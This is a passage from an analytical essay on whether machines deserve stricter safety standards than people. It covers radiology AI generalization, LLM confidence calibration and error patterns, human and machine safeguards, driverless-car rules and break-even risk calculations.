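*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, reports less dramatic losses. It covers recent studies that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI scans both at its original hospital and elsewhere. The median fall in AUROC was only about 0.03. The review also cites an earlier one of 86 algorithms, in which 81 per cent did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

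Only six studies met the new review's conditions. The reviewers screened 318 abstracts and rejected 211 because the researchers had not tested the model on outside data. Models that have been tested on outside data may also be better than those that haven't.

Specificity didn't consistently fall in new hospitals in the studies covered by Suleman and colleagues, although they conclude that it suffers most there. Four of the six studies report both sensitivity and specificity at the original and new hospitals, and specificity fell in two of them and rose in the other two. Where it rose, by 2 to 4 percentage points, sensitivity fell by about 5, which could be another case of scores drifting downwards past a fixed threshold. The largest fall in specificity, 24 points, comes from one small study of neck fractures, in which a model's specificity dropped from 94 to 70 per cent among older patients.

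An average for a whole hospital can also hide large differences between its patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating patients who resemble those in the training data from those who don't. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs it. If the network is trained only on the original hospitals' patients, it reconstructs the data of similar patients well and that of unusual patients badly, so a larger reconstruction error indicates a less familiar patient.

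One study tested how well models predict deaths at a new hospital, using data on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. The models predicted death within 30 days rather than diagnosing a condition. Each hospital was treated in turn as the new one, with a model trained on the other four. The study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

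At all five hospitals, predictions were markedly worse for the unfamiliar patients. At four of them, the model seemed to do worse than it had where it was trained. At three of those four, the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to patients like those in the training data, so the model had not become worse at predicting for such patients. At the fourth, the gap persisted, so unfamiliar patients did not fully explain it.

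The Brier score may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because it rises when deaths are more common, even if the predictions are as good as they can be without information about individual patients. Predicting the true death rate for everyone gives a score of 0.029 in a group where 3 per cent die and 0.074 in a group where 8 per cent die. If unfamiliar patients are also sicker, their higher death rate explains part of their higher score.

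Even so, the method makes the third premise more precise. A test at one hospital can be good evidence about many of the patients at another, and the second hospital can estimate which ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest withholding the model's predictions for the remaining patients if there are few of them, and adapting the model if there are many.

### Radiologists and new equipment

Radiologists also have operating points, although nobody sets them numerically. In the 2008 study *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their sensitivity ranged from 63 to 97 per cent and their specificity from 34 to 85 per cent.

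The set included only about 30 cancers, so chance could explain much of the range in sensitivity. It can't explain the range in specificity, which is based on about 170 healthy women. Radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms found as many of the cancers as those who did, but their specificity was 10 points lower. A patient who moves to another hospital may therefore face a very different threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, even if fully licensed human doctors do all the reading.

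When screening programmes replaced film with digital images, radiologists' equipment changed much more than it would in a software update. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition* covers 7.3 million Dutch screenings between 2004 and 2011. Sensitivity rose from 70.0 to 74.4 per cent and specificity fell from 99.1 to 98.5. Although specificity fell by only 0.6 percentage points, the number of women called back rose by half, from 14.0 to 21.4 per 1,000. Other things also changed over those years, so the new machines may not have caused all of these changes.

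Results elsewhere differed. In *The impact of conversion to digital mammography on cancer detection*, Blanks, Given Wilson and colleagues (2018) analysed 11.3 million screenings in England and found that the call-back rate hardly changed. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports that radiologists in New South Wales found fewer invasive cancers when they switched, before the detection rate rose again. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, increased at first.

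Smaller differences in equipment also affect people, though not always the same differences that affect models. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with a combination of leading models on 28,278 mammograms. Higher X-ray exposure lowered the models' specificity by 4.5 points per standard deviation but had no clear effect on the radiologists'. Pressing the breast harder lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no clear effect on the models'.

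These studies support a moderate version of the second premise. People's accuracy shifts with their equipment, but no national programme lost nearly all its sensitivity for a disease, whereas the X-ray networks did for edema at Stanford. Radiologists can see that the new images look different, discuss them with colleagues and adjust, while a model's threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. However, these results are averages over many readers, and none of the studies followed individual radiologists from one hospital to another, which would be the closest human equivalent of external validation.

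### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that a diagnostic model can do good in ordinary use comes from a randomized trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

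Interval cancers were also less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was clearly worse on this measure, and the results showed that it was not.

According to Lund University, the AI model's risk scores determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, and the model also marked suspicious areas for them. The 80.5 per cent figure therefore measures how the radiologists and the model performed together, and is not comparable with the Swiss figures, where the model made every decision alone.

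Random assignment makes the comparison within the trial very reliable, because both groups were screened in the same programme over the same period. The trial does not show what would happen with a different make of mammography machine. If a new machine lowered the model's scores, as the Philips machine did for a different model in Switzerland, the model would rate more women with cancer as low-risk. One radiologist instead of two would then read their mammograms, and the model would probably mark fewer of the suspicious areas. The radiologist could still find the cancer, but with less help than radiologists had in the trial.

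## Safeguards built for human errors and for machine errors

Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's leg before an operation so that the surgeon operates on the correct leg. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give these as examples of how institutions have adapted to human error. They argue that AI makes a different kind of mistake and so needs some different safeguards.

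Schneier and Sanders describe several patterns in human errors. People mostly go wrong at the edge of what they know, so their errors cluster, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and they will often admit when they don't know something. Schneier and Sanders claim that language models' errors lack these patterns. They say a model can go wrong at any time and on any topic, and expresses the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

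If machines make errors differently from people, many familiar safeguards would not work on them. An editor who finds one wrong date in an article checks the other dates, which makes sense only if errors cluster. A hospital can let junior doctors work at night partly because they usually call a senior colleague when a case is beyond their ability.

A program with fixed weights doesn't get tired, so that part of the claim holds. The rest fits some models and tasks, but newer evidence contradicts it as a general rule.

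### Confidence and admitted ignorance

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to answer questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, but 79 per cent of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern.

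One test asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to say how likely the guess was to be close. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, compared with a true figure of 9.6 per cent. Across the whole test, the reasoning models' average confidence of 53.5 per cent nearly matched their success rate of 54.2 per cent. The other models averaged 66.5 per cent confidence but had a success rate of 52.8 per cent.

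ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each of 200 four-option questions. They used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who guessed every answer and gave a confidence of 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105, but five of the models did worse than the guesser.

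The two scores were nearly equal even though the volunteer got only 70.5 per cent of the answers right, compared with Gemini's 82.7. If each had given every answer the same confidence, equal to their overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04. The volunteer was better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, though one person is very little evidence.

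A badly overconfident model can still give useful warnings. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to solve. On the 87 problems that counted, its average estimate was 62 per cent, but it solved only 9 (10 per cent). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes show only a rough pattern, but a mathematician with limited time should probably start with the 17 problems the model rated highest.

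A hospital could use confidence in a similar way by sending a model's least confident answers to a doctor. But somebody has to choose the cut-off using past cases, so the cut-off may not suit new conditions, much as a diagnostic model's operating point may not suit a new scanner.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of subjects correctly, but Llama described 30 per cent falsely and Gemma 58.7 per cent, because Llama declined more often. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that don't exist. The models accepted these concepts as real 16.2 per cent of the time when asked directly, but made up a meaning 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what one meant. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' difficulty ratings for exam questions barely predicted which ones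 they would get wrong themselves.

Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that nobody can count on a model to admit ignorance, but they overestimate how reliably people do. The radiologists who missed the gorilla did not know they had missed anything.

### Errors that cluster in unfamiliar places

The evidence that machine errors are not random is stronger. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), the rate of false statements in real conversations ranged from 60 per cent for maths problems and dates to zero for jokes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each demands. A model whose reasoning is at level 2 will probably fail a question that demands level 4. These ratings predicted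 more accurately than standard methods which questions 15 models would get right, especially on new kinds of task, which would be impossible if the errors were random.

The clusters can be very narrow. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, had a larger model study the failed outputs of five small ones and write short programs, or filters, to recognize repeated mistakes. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote TypeScript code, the filters caught 99.3 per cent of its failed outputs, and three of them caught 75.2 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B on the same task, they caught only 4 per cent. On another coding task, filters caught 69.4 per cent of errors by the model they were written for, but only 24.4 per cent of errors by the other models. An engineer who has learned one model's error patterns may therefore have to learn new ones when the model is replaced.

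Machine errors also need not cluster on the questions that people find hard. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which officials publish the share of students who got each question wrong. Of two models with almost the same score, one could fail on questions that most students also got wrong and the other on questions that most students got right. When models had time to reason, human difficulty explained only 18 per cent of the variation in their average success from question to question. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which examines models that mark school answers, found no reliable link between the models' performance and human difficulty.

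So language models' knowledge does have limits, but not where a teacher would expect them. This matches research on human projection, in which people expected ChatGPT to fail on problems that people find hard.

### What the human safeguards rely on

**Limits on working hours** are meant to prevent errors caused by tiredness. American truck drivers may drive for 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and British and EU drivers usually for 9 hours a day. The evidence from medicine is mixed. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that first-year doctors in intensive care made serious errors 36 per cent more often when their schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more than when shifts were shorter. But in 2016 Karl Bilimoria and colleagues reported a trial with 117 American surgical training programmes, in which looser limits on shift length did not lead to more deaths or serious complications,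 though both groups still had a weekly limit of 80 hours. Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand patients over more often, which creates new chances for error.

**Surgical checklists** guard against forgetting. A surgeon knows that a patient needs antibiotics before the first cut but may not think of it that morning. In a 2009 study, Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. A 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals by David Urbach and colleagues found a fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals had less room for improvement, and staff may tick boxes without doing the checks when a checklist is compulsory. Checklists help with lapses but not with gaps in competence, so one would not have helped Uber's program, which had no lapse to correct.

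**Double reading**, in which two radiologists examine the same scan, works because their errors are partly independent. In 2008 Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled studies of breast screening in which a further reading settled disagreements. Two readers found between 2 and 15 per cent more cancers than one and called back slightly fewer women. British screening and many European programmes use two readers, while American clinics usually use one.

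Schneier and Sanders suggest a machine version, in which you ask a model the same question several times in different words and combine the answers. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of questions wrong. A majority of three answers would be wrong 10.4 per cent of the time if the model's errors were independent across attempts, but still 20 per cent if it failed on the same questions every time.

Using different models doesn't always solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models presumably pulled the vote down, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14 per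 cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, which suggests that this safeguard could weaken as models improve.

**Graduated licensing** relies on people learning from experience. A 2011 review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that crash rates among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5 per cent in the first year after the schemes began. Some of those crashes may only have been delayed. The same year, Scott Masten and colleagues compared American states with strong schemes to those with none. Fatal crashes were 26 per cent less common among 16-year-old drivers but 12 per cent more common among 18-year-olds, perhaps because more of them were just starting to drive alone.

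**Appeals** need reasons that someone else can examine. A judge explains a ruling in writing, and a higher court looks for mistakes in the explanation. This works less well if the stated reasons weren't the real ones, which can happen with both judges and machines. Schneier and Sanders warn that language models can produce plausible but ridiculous explanations of their errors. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions made with AI, but the explanation is only useful for an appeal if it describes what led to the decision. Appeals also come too late for most driving errors.

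### Current rules for machines

Most of the British rules for driverless cars in this table are not yet in force. The government plans to start the main scheme in the second half of 2027.

| Subject | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where driverless cars may go | Makers define the conditions, and states can require permits | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorize a vehicle for stated places and conditions | Authorities approve a type of vehicle for the conditions its maker declares |
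| Crashes and incidents | Companies report to NHTSA | The Act provides for independent inspectors | Makers report safety-critical incidents to the authorities |
| Faulty driving software | Makers must recall vehicles with a safety defect | Ministers will be able to suspend or withdraw an authorization | Makers need approval for updates that affect approved features |
| Remote assistance | No federal standard | Companies that run cars without a responsible person inside will need a licence | Remote staff may help an approved car but not drive it |
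| Harm from diagnostic software | Makers report within 30 days and hospitals within 10 working days | Makers report serious incidents within 15 days | Makers report serious incidents within 15 days |
| Planned updates to diagnostic software | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve them in advance | The regulator has agreed principles with the FDA and Health Canada | The AI Act requires no new assessment for changes planned at the first one |

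The biggest contrast is that British and EU law provide for an official assessment before a driverless car goes into ordinary service, while under American federal law regulators mostly intervene afterwards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that federal vehicle standards mainly concern cars with human drivers. Lockridge (2026) explains in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the national strategy the US government released in September changes no rules.

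A federal driving test for automated cars may follow. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA plans to identify the "behavioral competencies" these cars need, and ways to test them, before the current presidential term ends. The agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget says the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable. These aims are sensible, but a test that every company knows in advance could share the weakness of pilots' emergency drills, in which nothing comes as a surprise.

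### Limits on where a car may drive

An operational design domain limits where and when a self-driving car can operate, much as a learner's permit restricts a new driver. The maker sets these limits to match the conditions it has tested, and the software keeps the car within them. Regulators can narrow them further, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Waymo issued two recalls within days of the ban, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

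This safeguard is the only one that directly addresses the first premise, because it keeps the car away from untested conditions. It doesn't protect against dangers that arise inside the approved area. If a lane closes on an approved freeway, the car must detect the closure before it can respond by leaving. School buses are an even harder case because they are part of the ordinary traffic that any city service has to handle.

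### Crash reports and recalls

American companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give a deadline of five days if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a tow truck removed a vehicle. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA's staff look for patterns and decide which crashes to investigate. Individual human drivers don't have to send such reports to a national regulator.

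Besides mileage, the reports can lack other information that matters for judging new conditions. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to give the size of their fleets. They can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a car failed in conditions its maker had approved. Another gap, which Consumer Reports criticizes, is that a crash involving a car with driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because the car was towed.

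Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash is missing too. If one in 200 mishandled situations injures someone, to use the invented figure from earlier, a fleet would mishandle about 200 on average before the first injury. This is why investigators in the school-bus cases relied largely on cameras and witnesses.

A bill before Congress would fill some of the gaps. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, companies would have to report miles driven as well as crashes. For each version of their software, they would also have to write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the software is safe in the conditions it is meant for.

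A recall starts when the maker or NHTSA concludes that vehicles have a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually new software, which the company can send to every car remotely. The weak point is the diagnosis, because an update may leave the defect in place if engineers have misidentified the cause.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how this can go wrong. The company updated its software in June to handle construction zones better. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight more incidents with closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. It filed the new recall on 19 November. Neither update removed the problem, though the cars may have improved each time. We can't tell, because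 nobody has published how many closed lanes they passed correctly.

### Remote assistance

With remote assistance, the car sends pictures and a question to a person, who answers or suggests a path. This is like a junior doctor calling a senior colleague, and it has the same weakness: the car, like the junior doctor, has to recognize that it needs help. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian started moving before anyone could advise it. Even when a car asks for help, the remote worker may give a wrong answer, as one did about a school bus in Austin, or may have too many other cars waiting.

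School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Tesla and five other companies how often their agents step in. All of them refused to say, so it is hard to tell how much they depend on these agents. Markey also found that the delay in communication between car and agent varied widely, and that many of Waymo's agents had no American driving licence. Those agents may be excellent drivers at home, but a licence from another country doesn't assure us that they know what drivers must do around an American school bus.

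Remote assistance agents are people, so safeguards built for human errors suit them. Companies could limit agents' hours, ask two agents about serious cases, and start new agents on easy questions. NHTSA has opened a public docket on guidance that covers remote assistance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

When remote help fails, people at the scene have to deal with the vehicle. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to move a stalled Waymo. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head told companies in July to deal with a "clear pattern" of such interference.

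### Simulating past and invented situations

Engineers can run recorded sensor data through a new version of the software and see whether it does better, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. This is harder when the new version acts differently. If it brakes a second earlier, the car is no longer where the recording shows it, so a simulator has to calculate what the sensors would detect from the new position. It also has to predict how other people would react, because a real cyclist might swerve off the recorded path.

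In 2021 John Scanlon and other researchers at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in and around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. It avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other vehicle. The perfect result is less impressive because many of those crashes began with speeding or running a red light, which a program that obeys the law doesn't do. The second figure is a better measure of how the software handles other people's mistakes.

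Simulators can also produce situations that the fleet has never encountered. Engineers can make a pedestrian walk faster or add fog, and in 2026 Waymo presented a system that generates scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. But somebody still has to think of the situation, and a car driving past a school bus to get out of the bus's way is harder to think of than a tornado. EU rules let makers use simulation as evidence for approval if they can show that the simulator is realistic enough.

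### Checks in the hospital

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) proposes that hospitals without research staff alter existing scans in controlled ways and see how a model's results change, as a cheap alternative to full external validation. Soliman tried this on a model that detects lung nodules, using 21 CT scans containing 126 nodules. Adding noise to imitate a lower X-ray dose had little effect, but making each slice 5 millimetres thick reduced the share of nodules found from 45.2 to 26.2 per cent.

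Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the model did worse on the thick slices at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A hospital that uses thick slices would learn that it should change its scanning settings or not use the model. Human readers also find small nodules harder to see on thicker slices, so the test would be more informative if radiologists also read the same altered scans.

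A check on 21 scans can easily miss a rare type of patient. The result also shows only how the model performed on the day of the test, and the scanner's maker may update its software a month later. Hospitals therefore need to repeat the check or keep comparing the model's reports with what doctors eventually find.

### Approving updates in advance

Makers of medical software once had to either leave a model unchanged while patients and scanners changed, or improve it and go back to the regulator for each significant change. In 2022 Congress confirmed the FDA's power to approve a plan for future changes along with the product.

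The plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the maker intends, such as retraining the model for a new make of scanner. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version, including the score the new version must reach. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release an update that follows it without a new application. Any change outside the plan still needs the usual review.

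The plan sets out beforehand what evidence the new version needs, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the old version's track record. But like any test, the plan's tests can miss poor performance in some conditions. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 85 per cent, and the new version detects 92 per cent of cancers on familiar scanners and 60 per cent on a new one. If a tenth of the cancers in the test come from the new scanner, the overall figure is 88.8 per cent and the update passes. A regulator can prevent this by requiring a separate result for each scanner, but only for scanners that someone thought to include.

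### Shared repairs and borrowed judgement

Schneier and Sanders were writing about language models, and they have a point there, because a chatbot that gives medical advice has no equivalent of an operational design domain or a five-day crash report. But driverless cars and diagnostic software do have counterparts to the safeguards built for human errors.

Some machine safeguards do things that no human safeguard can. Engineers can give a program exactly the same input as often as they like, whereas a pilot who repeats an emergency in a simulator won't be surprised by it the second time. When one driver learns not to enter floodwater, other drivers don't learn it too, which is why public campaigns go on for years. Rivers reports that Waymo's November recalls covered its whole driverless fleet, and a successful repair would reach every car, as would a bad update.

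Other safeguards depend on people, who make the errors that older safeguards were meant to catch. Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road but looked at her phone. A doctor who receives a model's doubtful cases may be tired or may trust the model too much. A company that uses such a system still needs safeguards against human error, and has to apply them to a job that may involve long periods with nothing to do.

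There is also much less evidence about how the machine safeguards affect outcomes. Researchers have compared outcomes in hospitals before and after the adoption of checklists, and in states with and without graduated licensing. For recalls, the public evidence is often only a count of incidents after the repair.

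## Whether weaker evidence justifies a stricter standard

Even if a machine's test results are weaker evidence about new conditions than a person's track record, that alone doesn't justify a stricter standard, because somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers can't make this decision for the public, and that no major jurisdiction has yet made it for AI. In aviation, experts agreed on an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion.

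The same limit on risk can lead to different pass marks for a person and a machine. Suppose an official wants risk in new conditions to stay below 1, and thinks it could be up to 1.5 times the measured risk for a person and up to 4 times for a machine. The official then has to require a measured risk below 0.67 from the person and below 0.25 from the machine. But if nobody has tested the new conditions, there may be no basis for choosing 4 or any other multiplier.

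### Three demands

People who say machines should "do better" may want them tested more before use, held to a lower measured error rate, or used only in familiar conditions.

Weak evidence is most directly a reason for more testing, provided that the tests include the conditions in doubt. In *How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, two Carnegie Mellon professors object to approving driverless cars on the basis of accident-free miles. Such miles count only if the test conditions roughly match those of later use, which is hard to establish for neural networks. The professors would require developers to disclose how they link test conditions to later use, and to give evidence for the link.

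A car's makers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 flooded junctions. They need about 4,700 if it fails once and about 6,300 if it fails twice. These figures assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes that assumption and also finds that each further failure adds significantly to the testing required. In some cases it examines, a clean record gives less confidence than one with a few failures, presumably because a clean record may mean that the tests were too alike.

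Weak evidence also supports restricting a machine to familiar conditions until it has been tested in new ones. If a self-driving car is kept out of snow, for example, nobody has to guess how badly it would drive there.

The case for requiring a lower measured error rate is less direct. Halving a car's crash rate on dry roads provides little new evidence about how it will drive in snow. But a lower rate gives the machine a bigger lead over people, so it could lose some of that lead in other conditions and still outperform them.

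### How much worse a machine can afford to be

Set the human risk at 1 in all conditions. Let *m* be the machine's risk in familiar conditions, *u* the share of its exposure that is unfamiliar, and *r* its risk there. The machine is exactly as risky as people overall when

(1 − *u*)*m* + *ur* = 1

which gives *r* = (1 − (1 − *u*)*m*)/*u*.

If *m* is 0.2 and 5 per cent of exposure is unfamiliar, the break-even value of *r* is 0.81/0.05, or 16.2. The machine can therefore be about 16 times as risky as a person in unfamiliar conditions before it loses its overall advantage. If 20 per cent is unfamiliar, it can be only about 4 times as risky. The table gives break-even values for other cases.

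| Unfamiliar share of exposure | *m* = 0.8 | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Lowering the measured error rate helps a lot if the machine is barely safer than people. With 5 per cent unfamiliar exposure, cutting *m* from 0.8 to 0.2 more than triples the break-even value, to about 16. Cutting *m* further to 0.1 adds little, and even a machine that never failed in familiar conditions would have a break-even value of only 20. Halving the unfamiliar share to 2.5 per cent has a much larger effect, raising the value at *m* = 0.2 from about 16 to about 32.

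Suppose people would cause 100 serious injuries a year in some city. The next table compares three policies, with *m* at 0.2 and *u* at 5 per cent. Under the restriction, people do the unfamiliar driving.

| Policy | Injuries if *r* is 0.2 | Injuries if *r* is 16.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the driving | 100 | 100 |
| Machines drive only in familiar conditions | 24 | 24 |
| Machines drive everywhere | 20 | 100 |

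Compared with letting machines drive everywhere, the restriction leads to 4 more injuries if they would have coped with unfamiliar conditions and 76 fewer if they would have done terribly. Banning them leads to 76 more injuries than the restriction in either case. This is a strong argument for restriction, but it depends on someone being able to recognize unfamiliar conditions in advance and a person being available to drive in them. The restriction also doesn't help with hazards inside the approved area, such as stopped school buses.

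### What the calculation leaves out

People are probably also worse in unfamiliar conditions. If their risk there is 3 instead of 1, their overall risk with 5 per cent unfamiliar exposure is 1.1. The machine's break-even risk in those conditions then rises to 18.2, but that is only about 6 times the human risk, a smaller multiple than if the human risk had stayed at 1.

The break-even value also depends on severity. If the machine's crashes in unfamiliar conditions do twice as much harm on average as other crashes, the break-even value falls from 16.2 to 8.1. An odd error can make a crash worse, as it did when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

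The answer also depends on which human drivers the machine is compared with. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, notes that drivers' performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions, which an overall comparison can hide. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), British law uses "careful and competent" drivers as the standard and also requires road safety to improve overall. If careful drivers have half the average risk, the break-even value falls to 6.2. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* includes adaptability to road conditions among the expected behaviours, so good average performance might not be enough.

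*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring an AI system to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. If this requirement applied to each situation separately, it would rule out the trade-off in the calculation. A car that was 16 times as risky as a person in snow would fail, however well it drove in June.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives an extreme hypothetical example of what an average can hide. American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. He wants cars to meet several minimum requirements at once, including no substantial shift of risk onto any one group, though he doesn't demand perfection on any of them. The case for these requirements doesn't depend on the evidence being weak, because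 they would make sense even if everyone knew the risks exactly.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that standards should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. People often misreport why they decided something, so it seems unfair to reject a neural network because nobody can trace its reasoning. A similar argument about evidence would be that we don't test learner drivers in snow, so we shouldn't insist on testing self-driving cars in it.

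The argument about evidence is weaker than the one about transparency, because it holds only if test results are equally informative about people and machines, and often they aren't. In the Swiss mammography study, radiologists coped with a make of scanner on which a model missed many cancers. The argument is stronger where evidence about people is also limited, as with a rare disease on a new type of scanner.

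The stakes also differ, because a learner drives one car while one program may drive thousands. Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that an algorithm can affect millions of people, and reply that a supreme court does too and should meet an equally high standard. By that reasoning, a driverless fleet should meet a higher standard than a learner. Koopman argues that society tolerates 18-year-old drivers partly because they are a small share of traffic and soon improve, but a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old could make up most of the traffic and not improve.

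Zerilli and colleagues also distinguish between checking qualifications and monitoring results, and they want both wherever the stakes are high. A driving licence mostly checks qualifications. Applying their view consistently might therefore mean monitoring human drivers more closely, instead of asking less of machines. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. The stricter standard would then be based on strong evidence that machines can meet it.

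*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard of transparency with two arguments. The first is that people design algorithms and can change them, so they are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do. The paper's example is the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. One faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. The flaw was that the design relied so heavily on one sensor, and saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing doesn't reveal that flaw.

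This is a good reason to inspect designs and to test what happens when a part fails, but it doesn't show that the machine needs a lower error rate than a person. Machines also have an advantage here, since engineers can disconnect a sensor and observe the result.

Their other argument bears more directly on new conditions. People predict one another by attributing beliefs and aims. For example, a driver who sees deep water and wants to get home will probably turn round. Nobody can predict some networks this way. A network that recognizes dogs may depend on a combination of pixel colours that matches no human concept, in which case observers can't use its "reasons" to predict what it will do with the next picture, and they lack a kind of evidence that they have about people. But this justifies discounting the test result only until other evidence makes up for the missing kind, and researchers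 have had some success in predicting models' errors without attributing beliefs to them.

Hill adds that human prejudice will continue in predictable ways, while a machine may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways. An auditor working from a list of familiar prejudices could miss this, so the example also supports broader testing.

### The victims of delay

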